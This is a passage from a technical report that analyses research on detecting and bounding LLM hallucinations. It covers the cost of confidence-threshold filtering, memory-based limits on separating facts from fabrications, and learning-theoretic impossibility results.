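$t$ has no simple formula, but trial and error gives about 0.985. At that value, the filter discards $0.985^{1.8}$, or roughly 97%, of the correct answers.

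| Per 10,000 questions | No filter | 5% of all questions | 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the raw score | none | 0.710 | 0.985 |
| Correct answers given | 7,500 | 3,451 | 199 |
| Wrong answers given | 2,500 | 500 | 10 |
| Wrong share of answers given | 25% | 12.7% | 5% |
| Correct answers lost | 0% | 54% | 97% |

At the stricter target the system declines 98% of all questions, which hardly counts as a working product. The two ways of counting start close together and then drift apart, as a few more targets on the same curves show (also calculated here):

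| Error target | Correct answers lost, if the target is a share of all questions | Correct answers lost, if it is a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 15% | 13% | 35% |
| 10% | 29% | 75% |
| 5% | 54% | 97% |

The two targets diverge because the first measures errors as a share of all questions, so every abstention makes it easier to meet. A system that answers 100 questions out of 1,000 and gets half of them wrong has an error rate of 5% by this measure. The second target measures errors only among the questions answered, so the filter has to select a group of answers that is 95% correct. On these curves such a group is tiny, because the error rate falls slowly as the score rises. Even at a raw score of 0.985, about 6% of answers are wrong.

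Both counts are valid. The share of all questions suits an operator who wants to limit the total number of false statements a service makes, while the share of answers given suits a reader deciding whether to believe a given answer. Yona and colleagues are concerned with trust, so the second measure seems more natural for their purpose, and it would have made their tax look much larger.

### How far the figures depend on the curves

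The large jump from 54% to 97% is also a reason for caution, because it comes from the extreme top of two invented curves. The simulation shows that a threshold can reject many correct outputs even when confidence scores are well calibrated, but it doesn't measure how many a real system would reject.

One test is to replace the curves, assuming that the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, as far apart as each AUROC requires. The initial error rate is still 25%. The last two columns are again this report's own calculations.

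| AUROC | Loss given by Yona and colleagues | Loss with bell curves, 5% of all questions | Loss with bell curves, 5% of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 27% | 46% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | 7% | 11% |

The published figures are largely accurate by their own counting method, though 0.95 looks slightly too high. Under the stricter method, a detector at 0.85 rejects nearly half of the correct answers.

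Both kinds of curve are smooth, but a real detector's scores may not be. One detector might identify 42% of correct answers with certainty, perhaps because the model states certain well-known facts in a distinctive way, and do no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.71. It could eliminate errors by releasing only the answers it identifies, but this would withhold 58% of the correct ones. Another detector, also with an AUROC of 0.71, might identify 42% of errors with certainty and do no better than chance on the remaining answers. It could remove those errors without withholding any correct answers, but 16% of the answers given would still be wrong, and no threshold could lower that rate. To bring the error rate among answers given down to 5%, the first detector would have to withhold 54% of correct answers, while the second couldn't reach that target. Because AUROC hides such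 differences, Yona and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of utility against error.

Measured curves do vary this much. At the low-loss end, *SpanUQ* (2026) used a probe to score short passages of generated text and compared the scores with independent human judgements. Discarding the most uncertain 20% of passages cut the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%. These figures imply that the filter discarded about 12% of the correct passages. On the simulated curves, the same reduction from the same starting error rate would have discarded 38%.

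In Cacioli's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUROC of 0.717, almost the same as in the simulation. Keeping only its 30% most confident answers reduced the error rate from 7.3% to 1.3%. This discarded 68% of the correct answers, compared with 97% on the simulated curves. The measurement is rough because the 30% amounts to only 157 answers, two of them wrong, and the confidence scale had just four levels, so the cut-off may have fallen arbitrarily among tied answers.

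Other systems, like the detector that recognises only errors, have a floor below which no practical threshold can bring their error rate. When Phillips and colleagues tested the model Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring errors below 15% of the answers given unless the model abstained on nearly everything. Adding the probe lowered that floor. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports a similar limit for a newer model, gpt-6-luna, on XNLI, a test in 15 languages of whether one sentence follows from another. No threshold brought errors down to 5% of the answers given in any of the languages. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the same model made no errors on the more confident half of its English answers. These are classification tasks and only loosely resemble recalling a fact, but the contrast suggests that the share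 of correct answers a threshold withholds on one task shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

The share of correct answers lost also depends on the model's initial error rate. If the model is wrong on 10% of questions instead of 25%, reducing errors to 5% of all questions in the simulation means losing 20% of correct answers, and reducing them to 5% of answers given means losing 46%. This assumes that the more accurate model's errors are no harder to detect, which is doubtful if the easy ones disappear first.

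### Whether the gap is permanent

It is hard to dispute that today's confidence scores for correct and incorrect answers overlap, and that strict error targets therefore mean withholding many correct answers. It is less clear that this limitation is permanent, and Yona and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim it. In their introduction, they write that models "may" lack the power to separate truths from errors perfectly, but in their advice to other researchers they treat the loss of correct answers as "unavoidable". The abstract that ICML lists under the title *Position* makes a more careful claim, that without a strong ability to separate correct from incorrect answers, eliminating hallucinations completely requires aggressive abstention. This claim follows almost directly from what a threshold is, and it leaves open whether models could acquire that ability.

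Proponents of the stronger versions point out that models make some errors with high confidence and that probes for truth often fail on unfamiliar material. They cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but the same training did not get them to admit hallucinations. They also note that longer reasoning has often increased hallucination. They think a model can't learn to report errors that it doesn't represent internally. That would explain why the models didn't confess to hallucinations, but it's also possible that they had a usable internal signal that this training didn't reach. All of this evidence concerns existing models and methods.

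The AUROC for the same model can vary widely depending on which confidence score is used. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested the small model Qwen-7B on multiple-choice science questions. The average probability that the model assigned to the words of its chosen answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.555. When Phalod instead asked the model whether the same answers were correct, the AUROC was 0.886. Measuring only the first score could therefore have given the false impression that the model's own confidence was almost useless for detecting its errors.

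Asking again helped much less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. Qwen-7B's score rose only from 0.593 to 0.667, and the score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.614 to 0.494, which is no better than guessing. Asking again seems to help when a model makes a mistake on something it could work out, but far less when it has learned a falsehood.

Yona and colleagues accept that better probes may ease the trade-off, but doubt that a single internal marker of truth works for the whole range of obscure facts. Their doubt is reasonable, but neither the simulation nor the Neyman–Pearson lemma can confirm it, because the simulation assumes the overlap and Heng and Soh's version of the lemma assumes that every possible observation can occur with both correct and wrong answers. Proving a permanent limit on detection would require showing that some fabricated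 answers look the same as remembered facts in everything the model computes.

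## Why limited memory makes facts and fabrications look alike

Some facts, such as phone numbers and catalogue codes, follow no pattern. Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model without enough memory to store such facts exactly uses its memory best by giving some false claims the same confidence as the true ones. Their argument builds on the Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom devised in 1970 to save computer memory.

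A Bloom filter records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves. Suppose it has ten bits, all starting at 0, and has to record the words "ash", "elm" and "oak". Two fixed formulas, called hash functions, each turn a word into a position between 0 and 9. They turn "ash" into 1 and 4, "elm" into 4 and 7, and "oak" into 2 and 9, and the filter sets the bits at those positions to 1.

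| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To look up "fig", the filter computes its positions, say 3 and 7. Bit 3 is 0, so "fig" can't be in the set. The word "yew" gives 2 and 7, and both of those bits are 1 because of "oak" and "elm", so the filter accepts "yew" although nobody stored it. The filter accepts every stored word, but when half the bits are 1, it also accepts about a quarter of all other words. Reducing that share to 1% takes about 9.6 bits per stored word in a Bloom filter, and about 6.6 in the best possible structure for this task. Neither number depends on word length.

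For a Bloom filter, a positive result means that an item is in the set, so "yew" is a false positive. Guo and Li apply this usage to language models, where a false positive is a false claim that the model accepts as fact and a false negative is a true claim that it rejects. These terms are reversed for a hallucination filter, because its positive result means that a claim is a hallucination. Letting a false claim through is then a false negative, and rejecting a true one is a false positive. The names "accepted fabrication" and "lost fact" avoid this clash.

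### The price of a fact in bits

Guo and Li imagine a vast set of plausible claims, a few of which are randomly chosen to be facts. The training data contains every fact and no mistakes, and every claim outside it counts as false. After training, the model gives any claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the facts are random, the model can't work out which claims are true by reasoning. It can reliably score facts above fabrications only if it has stored some information about which claims are facts. In the theorem, the model's memory is the amount of this information, measured in bits. It can be far smaller than the file that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

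These conditions favour the model. Other impossibility proofs rely on questions that no program can answer or on facts missing from the training data, and neither problem arises here.

Let $F(s)$ be the share of facts that receive score $s$, and $N(s)$ the share of non-facts that receive it. When facts are a tiny part of the universe, the least memory that can produce these scores, in bits per fact, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

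$$\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,N)=\sum_s F(s)\,\log_2\frac{F(s)}{N(s)} .$$

The fraction is a likelihood ratio, as in the Neyman–Pearson rule. It measures how many times more common a score is among facts than among non-facts. The logarithm converts this ratio into doublings, and the sum averages the result over the facts. If facts and non-facts receive the same mix of scores, the divergence is 0 and the model needs no memory. If every fact and a quarter of the non-facts score "high", a high score is four times as common among facts, and the model needs $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per fact. For a given limit on errors, the theorem uses the smallest divergence possible for scores within that limit.

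We can see where the two bits per fact come from by building such a memory. Suppose we have a long numbered list of random recipes, each of which accepts any given claim with a probability of one in four. A recipe accepts all $n$ facts with probability $(1/4)^n$, so we need to try about $4^n$ recipes to find one that does. The model then stores only that recipe's number, which takes $\log_2 4^n = 2n$ bits. The recipe still accepts a quarter of the non-facts, because we chose it only for accepting the facts. Guo and Li's own constructions work much like this. They also prove that no method can use less memory, because the scores can't contain more information about the facts than the memory that produced them.

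### The best scores under log-loss

Developers often use log-loss to train models to estimate probabilities. A fact with score $x$ has a loss of $-\ln x$, and a false claim with score $x$ has a loss of $-\ln(1-x)$. At a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 for a fact and 2.3 for a false claim. At a score of 0, the loss is infinite for a fact and zero for a false claim.

Suppose the average loss may be at most $\varepsilon_F$ on facts and $\varepsilon_N$ on non-facts. If these limits are strict enough to require any memory, exactly one arrangement of scores meets them with the least. Every fact gets the same score $x$, a fraction $q$ of the non-facts gets that score too, and all other non-facts get 0, where

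$$x = e^{-\varepsilon_F}, \qquad q = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x)}, \qquad \text{bits per fact} = \log_2\frac{1}{q}.$$

With two bits of memory per fact, a model can narrow the universe of claims down to a quarter that contains all the facts. It then has no memory left to tell the claims in that quarter apart, so facts and fabrications there get the same score. The model could use some of its bits to give doubtful claims a middling score, which would let a threshold remove them, but it would reduce the loss more by using those bits to make the accepted part of the universe smaller.

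Suppose a model has two bits per fact, so that $q$ is 25%, and it scores 1,000 facts and 1,000 randomly chosen false claims. If both kinds of loss count equally, the best shared score is $1/(1+q) = 0.8$. The model gives 0.8 to all 1,000 facts and to 250 of the false claims, and 0 to the other 750. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 80% of the claims scoring 0.8 are true. Its AUROC is 0.875 over all 2,000 claims, but only 0.5 among the 1,250 claims scoring 0.8, and a threshold can only accept or reject those claims together.

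Giving more weight to one kind of loss moves the shared score up or down, but $q$ depends only on the memory. No threshold on these scores can therefore remove the fabrications and keep the facts.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Log-loss rules out rejecting a fact with certainty, because the penalty is infinite. A real system can afford to lose some facts, so Guo and Li also work out the cost of a plain yes-or-no decision. If the system loses a share $\ell$ of the facts and accepts a share $a$ of the non-facts, the least memory in bits per fact is

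$$(1-\ell)\log_2\frac{1-\ell}{a}+\ell\log_2\frac{\ell}{1-a}.$$

The table gives some values of this formula.

| Non-facts accepted | Bits per fact, no facts lost | Bits per fact, 10% of facts lost | Bits per fact, 50% of facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.0001% | 19.9 | 17.5 | 9.0 |

Accepting every fact and only 1% of non-facts takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, of memory per fact, the same as the best replacement for a Bloom filter needs. If 10% of the facts can be lost, the average over all the facts falls to about 5.5 bits. Storing only nine tenths of the facts would reduce it to 6.0, and the rest of the reduction comes from being able to choose the facts that are hardest to fit in as the ones to drop.

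Each additional bit of memory halves the fabrications the system accepts when it keeps every fact, and slightly more than halves them when it loses 10% of the facts, but in neither case do they reach zero. In an unlimited universe, a system that accepts no fabrications must either have unlimited memory or reject everything. Guo and Li point out that this rules out a "reverse Bloom filter", which would lose some facts but never accept a false claim. Giving up some correct answers to eliminate hallucinations completely would require such a filter.

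They conclude that thresholding only moves a system along the frontier between lost facts and accepted fabrications. This holds for any procedure that ends in a yes or a no and draws only on the model's memory, including a chain of several checks. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, give a similar bound in terms of the information in the scores themselves. If the scores carry at most $R$ bits per fact and a threshold keeps a share $\alpha$ of the facts, then the share of non-facts it accepts is at least

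$$2^{-(R+h(\alpha))/\alpha}, \qquad h(\alpha) = -\alpha\log_2\alpha-(1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha).$$

With two bits of memory per fact, keeping every fact means accepting at least 25% of non-facts. Keeping 90% of the facts lowers that minimum to 15%, and keeping half lowers it to 1.6%.

Adjusting a threshold does not always move a model along the frontier. A model whose memory is already arranged to minimise log-loss, as in the example with 2,000 claims, has only one score above 0, so a threshold cannot separate the claims it accepts. Discarding accepted claims at random until half the facts are gone would still leave 12.5% of the non-facts. To get down to 1.6%, a developer would have to train the model differently from the start, so that it used its memory for a well-chosen half of the facts. The balance between errors and lost facts thus depends on training as well as on the filter.

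### Two experiments

Guo and Li first trained three very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per string if any 15-letter string could be on it. The networks had 0.58, 1 and 2.18 parameters per string. Each training step used all the listed strings as facts and an equal number of new random strings as non-facts. Guo and Li varied the weight given to the loss on facts.

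In every setting, some non-facts scored high enough to overlap with the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts clustered tightly around one score, the pattern the theorem predicts. When the loss put little weight on facts, both sets of scores spread out. Guo and Li also measured the KL divergence between the two sets of scores and found it only about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the networks had reached.

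They then varied the fraction of the universe that was facts. When facts were 0.3% of the universe and both losses had equal weight, the scores carried 1.81 bits per fact, compared with a minimum of 1.61. By the formula for $q$, that minimum corresponds to about a third of the non-facts sharing the facts' score. Giving facts four times the weight lowered the minimum to 1.31 bits, which corresponds to 40%. Weighting facts more heavily therefore led to more accepted fabrications, and Guo and Li suggest that developers emphasize rejecting non-facts more.

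The fit was similar when facts made up 3% of the universe, but at 30% the excess over the minimum grew to 40–45%. The appendix also gives the density in the main experiment as 0.3%, which doesn't match a universe of $26^{15}$ strings, where only about one string in $10^{17}$ would be a fact. This discrepancy is less worrying because the same pattern appears at both 3% and 30%.

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li froze the model and trained a small add-on to recognise 10,000 codes, which were random 13-digit IDs in some runs and real ISBNs (book identifiers) in others. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits, so the model couldn't reject them by their format. Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum. The ISBN runs were no closer to the minimum than the random ones, so anything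 Qwen had learned about ISBNs in pretraining gave it no measurable advantage, although pretraining did make learning much faster.

These results closely fit a theorem about an ideal memory, although each setting was run only once. They are less informative about chatbots, because each model had to label a given string as true or false after training on at least 800,000 labelled non-facts, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers and rarely sees labelled fabrications.

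### How far the result reaches

Rejecting every fabrication takes infinite memory only if the set of possible answers is unlimited, and many real questions have a limited number of plausible answers. Storing a birthday takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5, bits. A model with that much memory for each person on a fixed list could store every date exactly and accept no wrong ones. The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters could hold about 235 million birthdays if they held nothing else.

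The theorem therefore matters only if models devote little memory to such facts, and Guo and Li argue that they do. Training methods discourage pure memorisation and favour grammar and other patterns, which improve many predictions, over isolated facts, which improve very few. The add-ons in the Qwen experiment stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model in that experiment, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in the training data. This is consistent with a shortage of memory, but four appearances may be too few for a model of any size to learn from.

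A separate team, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), tested for such a shortage more directly in *The Cost of Compression*. They trained add-ons for models of 8 to 32 billion parameters to give a random one-digit label for each of many invented names. Storing such a label exactly takes 3.3 bits. In theory, with 3.2 bits per label, at least 1.1% of answers would be wrong, and with 0.32 bits, at least 65%, compared with 90% for pure guessing. The results broadly fit this theory. As the number of names grew, the models gave more and more wrong labels for names they had trained on, and larger add-ons delayed the decline. So a model may fail to recall a fact even if it was in the training data. However, an add-on's size is only a rough measure of its memory, and the experiment shows how much the add-ons could hold, not the full models.

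Patterns among facts weaken the memory limit, because a model can work out some facts from others. In Wang and colleagues' tests, models handled more questions before their errors rose when several questions depended on the same label. But the patterns take up memory too. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model needn't store the fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother if it has stored the rule for grandmothers. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on such artificial relations and set the threshold low enough to accept every fact. Raising the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 led models of the same size to accept more false claims about the basic facts. Larger models were less affected, which suggests that increasing model size can reduce the overlap even if it never quite removes it.

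The theorem is about fabrications among claims drawn evenly from the whole universe of claims, but a chatbot gives its best-scoring answer to a question, so accepting 1% of fabrications doesn't mean that 1% of answers are wrong. Suppose each of a person's 364 wrong birthdays has a 1% chance of scoring as high as the right one. On average, 3.6 wrong dates would tie with the right one, and a model that chose at random among the tied dates would be right about 27% of the time.

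Those ties could help a detector, though, because a person has only one birthday. When several dates tie, repeated sampling will produce different answers, as it did when DeepSeek-V3 guessed Kalai's birthday. Guo and Li's theorem doesn't account for this evidence because its random facts have no such one-answer rule. Suppose that only 0.1% of wrong dates pass, which takes 10 bits per fact, and that the model answers only when exactly one date passes. It would then answer for 69% of the people it had stored and always be right. It would also answer for about 25% of the people it had never stored, and nearly all of those answers would be wrong. Each invented date would have the same score as a stored one, and no other date would tie with it, so repeated sampling would not help the detector tell them apart.

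Guo and Li claim only that no procedure can separate the fabrications from the facts using the score alone. Their proof supports a stronger conclusion for a memory that is exactly optimal. The scores then carry nearly all the information the memory contains about the facts, so a detector that read the model's weights or activations directly could do hardly any better. It is unclear how close real models come to this optimum. The overheads of 12% and 14 to 22% describe the information in the scores, and Guo and Li didn't measure whether the weights contained more. If the weights do contain more, a probe could find errors that the score misses.

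The limit also disappears when a system can consult a record outside the model, and Guo and Li give this as a reason retrieval helps. Their smallest transformer had to fit 15,145 strings into 8,767 parameters. A text file of about 240 kilobytes holds the same strings exactly, and a program that searched it would accept all of them and nothing else.

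## What the impossibility theorems prove about detection

Guo and Li's limit comes from a shortage of memory. Several other impossibility theorems don't assume limited memory, though most concern generation rather than detection.

### Detection in the limit

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) treats detection as a game, adapted from one E. Mark Gold devised in 1967 to study language learning. Here, a "language" is the set of statements that are true in some possible world. The detector is given a possibly infinite list of possible worlds but isn't told which one is real. An adversary picks the real world and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each eventually appears. The adversary also picks a model, represented by the set of statements it can output.

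After each new true statement, the detector can check whether the model can output certain statements, as long as the number of checks is finite. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means that at least one of the model's possible outputs is false. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right after some point, though it receives no signal that it has reached that point.

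In Karbasi and colleagues' example, the statements are whole numbers, and the true ones in world $i$ are the multiples of $i$. Suppose world 2 is real, so the detector receives only even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 doesn't hallucinate, because they are all even, but one that outputs the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are odd. After receiving only 8, 4 and 12, the detector can't rule out world 4. Once it receives 2, it can, and from then on the smallest number received so far identifies the real world. This smallest-number rule gives a detector for this collection of worlds, so Karbasi and colleagues are mistaken when they remark that none exists.

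Detection fails for a slightly different collection, which *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses to study language learning. In one world every number is true, and for each number there is another world in which only that number is false. Suppose the model can output every number. The adversary lists the numbers in order but holds back 1. If the detector never declares that the model hallucinates, the adversary never lists 1, and the detector is wrong in the world where only 1 is false. Each time the detector declares a hallucination, the adversary lists the number it held back and holds back the next unlisted number instead. The detector therefore either gets stuck on a wrong answer at some stage or raises infinitely many false alarms in the world where every number is true.

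In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which collections of possible worlds allow a learner to identify the real one from true statements alone. Every world in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its truths that no smaller world in the collection contains. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) compares a tell-tale to a fingerprint. The number 6 is a tell-tale for the multiples of 6. The world where every number is true has none, because for any finite set of numbers, there is a smaller world that contains them all and lacks just one other number. Most collections fail Angluin's test, including fairly simple ones.

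Karbasi and colleagues prove that a collection of candidate worlds allows hallucination detection exactly when it allows a learner to identify the real world. A learner that has identified the real world can detect hallucinations by checking each of the model's statements against it. Conversely, suppose that a detector exists. The learner discards every candidate world that lacks a true statement it has already seen. It then gives each remaining world to the detector as if it were a model's output, and the detector eventually flags any world that contains a falsehood. The first candidate that passes both tests is the real world.

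Detection becomes possible if the adversary must also reveal the false statements, labelled as false. The detector can then flag the model as soon as it sees a labelled false statement that the model could output. This works for every countable collection, meaning one whose worlds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, though they leave open how many labelled examples a detector would need. Their interpretation seems generous, because the detector in the game eventually sees every false statement with its label, so it can look claims up without having to generalise.

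The theorem's main limitation for real filters is that its detector gives one verdict on the whole model instead of sorting individual answers. In the limit, sorting answers is easy even with true examples alone, because a filter can flag each statement until it appears among the examples. Every truth eventually appears and no falsehood ever does, so the filter's verdict on each statement is eventually right. Such a filter would be useless in practice, since it suppresses every truth it hasn't already seen, but it meets the same standard of success. The impossibility also requires a model with infinitely many possible outputs, and real detectors, such as Terven and colleagues' selector, often do learn from errors.

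### From classifier errors to generation errors

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates. The bound covers arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from other facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors and at most one such fact per document, that false claims far outnumber true ones, and that all claims missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

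The model must also be calibrated, which here means that the claims it generates with a given probability must, on average, occur in natural text with that same probability. This kind of calibration concerns how often the model generates a claim, not how confident it is in an answer.

The idea of the proof is that new text will keep stating facts that the training data lacked. A calibrated model therefore has to give unseen claims about the same total probability as new text does. It can't know which unseen claims are true, and nearly all of them are false, so most of this probability goes to hallucinations. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the total at roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Call that share $m$. With $F$ facts, $H$ possible hallucinations and $n$ training documents, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

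$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

If half of all lunch reports appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunch reports it generates. The bound gives no reason to expect a model to invent article titles, since real titles usually appear in many places, or to get sums wrong, since sums follow rules. The bound weakens as training data grows unless we assume that unseen claims are equally likely to turn up in new text. *Innovation* (2026) calculates the point at which it no longer implies any minimum error rate.

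The bound is vacuous for birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term alone subtracts 0.82. A later theorem in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, shrinks this term to 2/364 and allows for questions and abstentions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on a billion birthday statements, a fifth of which are about people mentioned only once. By the new formula, it will get at least 19% of birthdays wrong.

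OpenAI's paper also places such bounds within a more general link between generating statements and classifying them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are randomly chosen errors. Let $E$ be the number of possible errors and $V$ the number of valid statements. The model serves as a classifier by accepting any statement that it would generate with a probability above $1/E$. Then

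$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times (\text{classifier error rate}) - \frac{V}{E} - \delta ,$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the training distribution gives them.

The proof uses a test that is half truths and half errors, so twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of truths it rejects. Each accepted error has a generation probability above $1/E$, so if the classifier accepts 10% of the errors, the model generates those errors more than 10% of the time. If the classifier rejects 10% of the truths, calibration means that the model assigns about 10% of its probability to rejected statements. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most $1/E$, so together they account for at most $V/E$ of this,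 and the rest goes to errors.

So poor classification implies poor generation, but the reverse doesn't follow. Suppose a model generates ten true statements with a probability of 7% each and 1,000 false ones with a probability of 0.03% each. It hallucinates 30% of the time, yet a threshold of 0.1% on its own probabilities separates the errors from the truths cleanly. This model is badly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model hallucinated, the theorem's threshold of $1/E$ could not cleanly separate its errors from its truths, but a detector can use a different score. The theorem's test also includes random errors, whereas a detector has to catch the errors a model actually makes.

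Kalai and Vempala cite methods that detect a model's hallucinations from its weights, its probabilities or its answers to further questions, and they consider these methods consistent with their bound. They argue that even an ideal model would generate plausible falsehoods if its goal were to predict text.

### Hallucination and breadth

A model can avoid errors by saying very little. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, in Gold's game, a program can always reach a point after which it generates only new true statements, for any countable collection of worlds. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the program only has to stay within some safe part of the truth. If each possible world consists of the multiples of some number, a program given 12 can safely continue with 24, 36 and 48, which are true in every world that contains 12. If the real world is the even numbers,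 this program never errs but misses five sixths of the truths.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most collections, a large class of models cannot both avoid errors and keep their breadth, meaning the ability to produce every truth missing from their training data. This class includes models that predict the next word, and the models learn from random true examples instead of an adversary's list. If a model's possible outputs matched the unseen truths exactly, anyone able to check what it could output could identify which world in the collection is the real one. For the collection of worlds in which at most one number is false, that would require determining whether any number is false, which true examples can never establish.

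This result bears on filters more directly than Karbasi and colleagues' theorem. If a model could produce any statement, and a filter passed the true statements and blocked the rest, the combination would have full breadth and no errors. So for these collections, no filter trained on truths alone can do this. For example, a filter that flags each statement until it appears among the examples eventually classifies each statement correctly, but it may never classify all of them correctly at the same time. Labelled false examples remove this obstacle too, for every countable collection.

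The trade-off is much milder if rare errors are acceptable. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) lets a generator make mistakes forever, provided they become ever rarer. For example, a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 19 mistakes in its first million outputs, and its error rate tends to zero. Allowing such errors helps most when the adversary permanently withholds much of the truth. If the adversary reveals only 10% of the true statements, a generator that must eventually stop making errors is guaranteed to produce 5% of the true statements, by the best known result. If errors are allowed at a vanishing rate, the guarantee rises to 90%.

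Even when the adversary reveals every truth, an error-free generator can be guaranteed to produce only half of them. This is because the generator may not repeat the adversary's examples, so it can't output any truth the adversary reveals first. Strauss and colleagues show that if a fixed share of the outputs may be repeats, however small, a generator can cover essentially all the truths while its error rate tends to zero.

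In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) show that for every error rate above zero, there is a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but no lower. Allowing more errors also doesn't always increase breadth. In one of their collections, a generator can avoid errors after some point while producing a vanishing share of the truths, and no amount of hallucination would raise that share. However, all these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could contain all their worlds. The worlds that computer programs can describe do fit on such a list, so these results probably don't set a minimum error rate for any practical system.

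### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalization, Cantor's method for comparing infinite sets. In the paper's setting, truth is a function that gives one correct answer to every question, and a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong however long it trains.

The proof uses a table with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each question. It defines the correct answers so that the model in the first row is wrong on the first question, the model in the second row is wrong on the second question, and so on.

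| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Chosen truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If questions can have many possible answers, the true answer to each question can differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, so each model is wrong infinitely often. The list can include every program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length, and Xu and colleagues place all current language models in this group. They conclude that no model can eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

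The argument also applies to detectors, since they answer questions about whether claims are true. But it proves only that every detector fails in some possible world, which may not be the real one. The truth in the table is chosen to contradict the models, and nobody has shown that facts about birthdays or drug targets contradict them in the same way.

OpenAI counters claims that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, this system would still hallucinate because it doesn't reproduce the truth function. They claim that even a model that can abstain will be wrong in some possible world if it answers any questions outside its training data.

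They also state that their theorem doesn't cover models that consult outside knowledge. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues extend the diagonal argument to models that give probabilities, and prove that a model can escape it by copying its answers from an oracle, an imaginary source that is always right. We therefore can't infer from this proof how well a search engine would do.

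### Knowing when to abstain

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong. The system can be any computer program that always finishes and replies "yes", "no" or "abstain". Imamura proves that, for certain pairs of sets $A$ and $B$ with no members in common, no such system can answer "yes" for everything in $A$ and "no" for everything in $B$.

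The proof supposes that some system could answer "yes" to every question in $A$ and to none in $B$. The system would then be a program for deciding which questions belong to a set that contains all of $A$ and none of $B$. Logicians have long known of pairs of sets for which no such program exists.

One classical pair consists of the programs that print 1 when given their own code as input and the programs that print 0. Suppose a system replied "yes" for all of the first and "no" for all of the second. A programmer could then write a new program that asks the system about whatever code it receives, and prints 0 if the reply is "yes" and 1 otherwise. When run on its own code, this program prints 0 if the system replies "yes" and 1 if it replies "no", so both replies are wrong. If the system abstains, the program also prints 1, so the system should have replied "yes".

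Imamura's example comes from arithmetic, where $A$ contains the statements that a standard set of axioms proves and $B$ contains the statements that it refutes. A program can settle any statement in $A$ or $B$ by searching through all possible proofs until it finds a proof or refutation of it. But some statements have neither, and the search never ends on those, so the difficulty is knowing when to abstain.

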